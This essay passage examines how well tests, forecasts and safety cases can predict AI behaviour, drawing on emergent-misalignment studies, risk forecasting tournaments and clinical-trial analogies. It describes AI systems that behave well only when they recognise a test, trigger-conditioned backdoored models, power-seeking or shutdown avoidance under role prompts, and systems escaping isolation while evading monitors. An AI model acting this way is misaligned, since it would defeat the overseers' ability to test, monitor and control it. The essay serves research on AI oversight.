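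Their correlation works better as an explanation than as a forecast. They reported averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and showed the layer with the best result, though the pattern also appeared in many other layers. The method ranks prompts by how strongly a given dataset will affect them, but it doesn't predict whether a new dataset will cause misalignment at all.

Theories of learning might eventually supply that step. Simon and colleagues report evidence that fine-tuning changes a language network only slightly, and that simpler equations can approximate the change. In those equations, a training example's effect on the output for another prompt depends on how similarly the weights influence the two outputs, which researchers can calculate before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' finding is consistent with this theory, but they didn't derive it from the theory, and they measured similarity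 differently.

The effect is also less stable than early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned network almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly switch the network between misaligned and well behaved. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the cause of the effect remains contested.

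### Arvan's argument that tests can't settle the matter

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks such research can't succeed even in principle. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, January 2025), he compares two rules an AI system might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Every test before that date gives the same result under both rules. The date has passed, but the same rule could be written with a later one.

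Arvan concludes that no amount of testing or interpretability can show which rule a system has learned, because researchers can examine only a tiny share of the endless situations it might meet. He says he has proved this in a peer-reviewed paper. He adds that if AI systems were misaligned, people would probably find out only after the systems had hidden it long enough to cause harm.

The first step is correct, but it applies to every science. All measurements to date fit both the rule that energy is conserved and the rule that energy is conserved only until 2040. Physicists rely on background theory to choose between them. Conservation of energy follows from the laws of motion being the same at all times, so an exception in 2040 would require those well-tested laws to change on that date too.

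A count of possible rules is not enough to support Arvan's claim about what would probably happen, because the number of bad rules that fit the tests doesn't determine how likely training is to produce one of them. He recommends controlling AI through police, military and social incentives, as societies do with people, but the evidence that incentives work, like the tests he criticizes, covers only a limited number of past situations.

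Background theory narrows the options for AI systems somewhat. Simon and colleagues report that networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. To follow Arvan's rule, a network would need some way to detect the date and a second way of answering, and nothing in ordinary training data would lead it to develop that combination. This tendency toward simplicity is a far weaker constraint than a conservation law, but it makes an arbitrary exception unlikely.

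It offers much less protection against a rule such as "behave well during tests". Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude sometimes represented words like "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, and that removing these representations could make it behave maliciously. A network that can already recognize tests needs little extra machinery to behave differently in them, and developers may unintentionally reward it for doing so. Betley's team showed that a network can learn this kind of conditional rule. The team fine-tuned some systems to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. These systems became misaligned only when the trigger was present, so someone who tested them without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

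## Earning credibility by forecasts, experiments and stated limits

Without a law that connects an AI system's training to its behavior, people who predict that behavior need another way to earn trust. They can build a record of successful forecasts, run experiments, or limit their claims to a stated use. All three are hardest for the prediction that AI will cause human extinction, because extinction could happen only once and forecasters can't build a record of predicting it.

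### Probabilities of catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider how a forecaster could justify an estimate of existential risk from AI to a skeptic. One way is to use a reference class of similar cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

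A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory, as scientists partly do for asteroids. They extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. They use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it.

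That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, was 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less.

A good record on other questions doesn't show which of these people to believe, because the usual scores barely change when a forecaster gets a tiny probability wrong. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores almost exactly 0. The forecasts differ by a factor of 10,000, but ordinary errors on other questions would hide the difference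 in score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. They calculate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95 percent chance of a better Brier score.

Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful and can inform policy. A summary of her article adds that explicit probabilities let people see who is consistently right about AI progress. This is true, but it doesn't solve the problem of scoring tiny probabilities. In the podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host of Doom Debates accused the two of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief. But the two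 accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and object only that these particular ones lack support.

Aryeh Englander made a stronger point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or, as they also claim, that it would probably increase the risk. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but has no bearing on how large the risk is.

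Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that climate scientists can project what happens if nobody cuts emissions and compare that with a world where people do, but that AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a useful product. A single probability of AI catastrophe therefore combines a judgment about AI with a guess about what people will do. Climate modelers keep the climate's response separate from guesses about human behavior by assuming an emissions scenario.

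Smaller failures have been accumulating since 2024. One was the July 2026 hack of the company Hugging Face, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists among incidents that misaligned AI agents caused. These incidents differ from the small impacts in the asteroid calculation because physics relates small asteroids to large ones, while nobody knows how the frequency of AI incidents relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

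### What makes a forecasting record informative

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record on them. A record is most informative when forecasters state many predictions in advance, a rule chosen beforehand settles whether each came true, and the results are compared with those of a simple method. Weather forecasters meet these conditions every day. Forecasters of AI have to wait much longer to learn whether they were right. Of 111 questions about AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, only 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

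The State of AI Report's *Predictions* show why the comparison matters. The annual report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Its hit rate of 48 percent shouldn't be judged against a coin toss, because most of the forecasts were about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would have scored well without knowing anything about AI.

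### How forecasters have done

The 2022 tournament is a better test, because its organizers wrote the questions and scored other people's answers. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Participants underestimated AI progress on four measures, where superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent.

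The participants weren't cautious about all technology, since they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it showed no sign of beating the trend rule. Accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risk, so the results so far don't favor either those who worry about extinction or those who don't.

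Experts made a similar mistake in late 2025, when the median expert on another of the institute's panels expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant five, and that earlier systems had together solved three. The forecast was still wrong, but AI ability improved less than the jump in the score suggests.

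People who follow AI closely have done better on tests of this kind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 forecasters, recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media, on their predictions for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
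| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were good for most test scores but poor for the effects of AI outside the laboratory. Epoch AI suggests that this is because forecasters had less data on those effects to extrapolate from. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high. The median forecaster gave this a 30 percent chance, and it happened. That single outcome can't show that the forecast was wrong, since events with a 30 percent chance should happen about three times in ten.

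About half the forecasters expected AI to do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030. They predicted test scores about as accurately as those who expected this later, so a year of scores didn't show which group was right about the longer run.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from February 2026, two of the scenario's writers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded its early predictions. They estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. For example, they had predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and found progress surprisingly slow.

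At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the final surge toward superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing and staff to slow, so they put the surge between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They published specific numbers and graded them openly, which few people who write about the future of AI do. But they graded their own work, and the dates depend on the later part of the scenario being right.

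The grade also depends on an uncertain starting point. After the scenario came out, METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a member of the team explained that, given this result, the scenario had assumed too much help from AI in early 2025. By late 2025, the team thought AI was giving about as much help as the scenario had assumed for the start of the year. Measured from the original estimate, that help seems to have hardly grown, though the team believes it grew a lot.

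Climate scientists could correct James Hansen's 1988 projection for its mistaken forcing, but nobody can correct *AI 2027* as cleanly because no established formula relates computing power and research staff to progress in AI.

The largest claims can't be judged yet. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 predictions. It marks his claim that AI systems will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 as open and his claims about superintelligence as pending.

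One way to connect short-term results to long-term risk is to ask people in advance what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes an attempt to do this with 22 participants, split into a group concerned about AI risk and a skeptical group. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their beliefs the most.

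Even a very good question would leave the two groups' estimates far apart. Suppose both groups agree that some event is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. If the event happens, then under Bayes' rule the concerned group's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 20 to 71 percent, but the skeptics' would rise only from 0.12 to 1.2 percent. The skeptics would need to see several such events to get near the concerned group's original estimate.

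### Experiments and clinical trials

AI researchers can run controlled experiments on the systems they study. An engineer can copy an AI system exactly, retrain one copy, and give both the same 1,000 tasks. If they behave differently by more than chance would explain, the retraining is the cause. Jan Betley's team used this approach to compare GPT-4o before and after training on insecure code. Climate scientists have only one Earth, so they can run comparable experiments, such as doubling carbon dioxide, only inside their models, where an error in the model can distort the result.

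Medicine is the best precedent for trusting experiments without much knowledge of the mechanism. In a trial that Britain's Medical Research Council published in 1948, doctors randomly assigned tuberculosis patients to bed rest alone or bed rest with the antibiotic streptomycin. After six months, 14 of the 52 patients on bed rest alone had died, compared with 4 of the 55 who also received the drug. Doctors could conclude that streptomycin saved lives without knowing how it acted inside the bacterium.

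A plausible mechanism can mislead people. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often come before sudden death, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed them. When researchers tested two of these drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats.

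Some of what makes clinical trials trustworthy doesn't carry over to AI. A pill sold after a trial contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial, but developers retrain or replace AI systems every few months. Each new version is more like a new drug, so a trial of the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one.

A large drug trial samples the variety of people who will later take the drug, but a thousand copies of an AI system have identical weights and share every flaw. The copies differ only in their tasks and some random choices, so testers have to sample the tasks that users will bring, including ones invented after release.

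Testers also can't safely measure the outcome that matters most. Doctors can count deaths, but nobody should give an AI system a real chance to seize power as a test. Testers have to use substitutes, such as a simulated opportunity, and a system might do well on these and still be dangerous, just as the heart drugs improved patients' heartbeats and were still dangerous. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* adds that current systems may be too limited to show the behavior researchers want to study. It compares studying these systems to studying human medicine using only laboratory mice.

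### Predicting rare behavior from a sample

Clinical trials often miss rare side effects because too few patients take part. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, researchers can say with 95 percent confidence only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000. By the same arithmetic, an AI system that causes no harm in 1,000 tests could still cause harm in 0.3 percent of requests, or three million times in a billion.

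In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the probability that each request produces a harmful answer, rather than from a count of harmful answers. This gives them more information from each test. The system chooses its words partly at random, so a request it refuses once might still produce a harmful answer one time in 10,000.

Let p be the highest probability one would typically find among n requests. They assume that, for large n,

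−ln p = K n^(−c),

where K and c are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Suppose −ln p halves each time the sample becomes ten times larger.

| Requests | −ln p | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1.15 | 32% |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests would probably see no harmful answers, but could forecast that 100,000 requests would include one that produced a harmful answer about a third of the time.

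The formula has some support that doesn't depend on AI. Mathematicians have proved that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, whether the data come from floods or chatbots. The researchers assume one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution, and their formula follows from it. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the Gumbel distribution is the right one of the three, or that a sample of 1,000 is large enough for the pattern to appear.

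Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each, fitted the formula to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and predicted the highest probability among up to 90,000 others. Their predictions were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 percent of the time overall, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000.

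Most forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true probability, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by a factor of thousands. Many of the true probabilities were tiny, so these misses didn't always matter in practice. The method underestimated the probability in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

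They also forecast whether telling a system to act in a role, such as a health assistant, would lead it to seek power or avoid being switched off. On questions where the sample contained no harmful choice, the predicted probability was off by an average of 0.14. The system was answering multiple-choice questions, though, and might act differently on a real task.

All these tests used artificial requests, and the larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the samples. People find new uses for a model, and attackers change their methods when one fails, so later requests may not resemble the sample. A fuller test would compare a forecast made before release with how often the behavior occurred among real users afterward. The large underestimates in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* are another reason for caution.

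### When an AI system recognizes a test

Samples and experiments are useful only if an AI system behaves in tests as it does in use. Volkswagen violated this condition by programming its cars to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Cold Takes points out that regulators could test cars on the road and examine the software that detected the test. If an AI system might seize power, testers can't safely test it in real use, and they can only partly examine how it works, because they understand so little of what happens inside a network.

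An AI system can learn to recognize tests without anyone programming it to. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that recognition of tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over one experimental training run. These figures include only cases in which the system's written reasoning mentioned a test, so they leave out any recognition it didn't write down.

Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a system does. If it does, the effect on results depends on how often the system recognizes tests. Suppose a system misbehaves in 5 percent of cases when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognizes a test. With 2 percent recognition, testers would measure a rate of 4.9 percent, and with 20.6 percent recognition they would measure 4.0 percent, which is a small error. With 95 percent recognition, they would measure 0.25 percent, a twentieth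 of the true rate.

If a system can recognize tests, comparing two copies of it can also mislead researchers. Suppose they retrain one copy to be honest and it deceives testers less often. The training may have made it more honest, better at hiding deception, or better at judging when it might get caught. The comparison shows that the training changed the test result, but not which of these explanations is right. Medical researchers reduce a related problem by not telling patients whether they are receiving the placebo. AI researchers can try to make tests indistinguishable from real use, but larger networks seem better at telling the two apart.

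Researchers can also suppress a network's internal signs that it recognizes a test, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Claude. This can reveal hidden bad behavior, but continued good behavior is weaker evidence, because the network may still recognize the test in a way the researchers didn't suppress.

### Safety cases

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power collect evidence of this kind into a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. By 2025, some developers had taken steps toward this. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a developer's commitment to identify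 the most immediate risks from systems that pursue misaligned goals and explain how it has reduced them to acceptable levels.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed practices for training systems to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring them during the reinforcement learning stage. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI also recommended that developers set thresholds that would stop them from going ahead, and track whether systems recognize tests. The proposal didn't cover use after training. By November, the company had introduced safety cases into its own work, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

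A safety case resembles Wendy Parker's idea of adequacy for purpose because both concern a particular use. An AI system might be safe for drafting letters but not for running a hospital's computers. As with climate models, people have to name the use first and then explain why their evidence is relevant to it.

A simple safety case for an AI system that repairs software might run as follows:

1. The system will repair software on a company's computers.
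2. In 10,000 realistic tests, it never tried to access anything outside its task.
3. It will behave in use as it did in the tests.
4. It will therefore almost never try to access anything outside its task.

For an aircraft wing, engineers can support the third step with physics. They bend the wing on the ground with more force than they expect in flight, and the same laws of mechanics apply in both places. The wing also can't behave differently because it is being tested. For an AI system, no law connects behavior in tests to behavior in use. More tests of the same kind don't help much, because a system that behaves well only during tests would produce the same results as one that always behaves well.

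Developers can try to avoid depending on that step. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it trains its most advanced systems without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and monitors them. The claim it has to defend is then about what the system can reach, which engineers understand better than what the system will do. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest systems try to break out, though this is informative only if those systems try their hardest.

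The layers of protection may not fail independently. If the isolation fails once in 100 attempts, the monitor misses one escape in 20, and the failures are unrelated, both fail once in 2,000 attempts. But a system clever enough to get through the isolation may also be unusually good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor missed half of the escapes, both would fail once in 200 attempts.

Developers also have to decide when a system is capable enough to need stronger evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a system's behavior. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, along with other tests, to decide where the limits lie. Perplexity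 is e raised to the power of the loss, so Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, the same uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

One advantage of perplexity is that scaling laws predict loss better than they predict most other things. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Two systems with the same perplexity can also differ greatly in how often they deceive people. Perplexity could help decide when a developer needs a safety case, but it can't support the claim that a system will behave in use as it did in tests.

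Containment can replace that claim during training, but only partly after release. A system that repairs software needs access to real files and often to a network, and people pay for what it can do with that access. OpenAI says that alignment becomes more important as its systems gain broader access. The safety case for a released system therefore has to include a prediction of how it will behave, and developers still have only tests, monitoring and past use to support that prediction.
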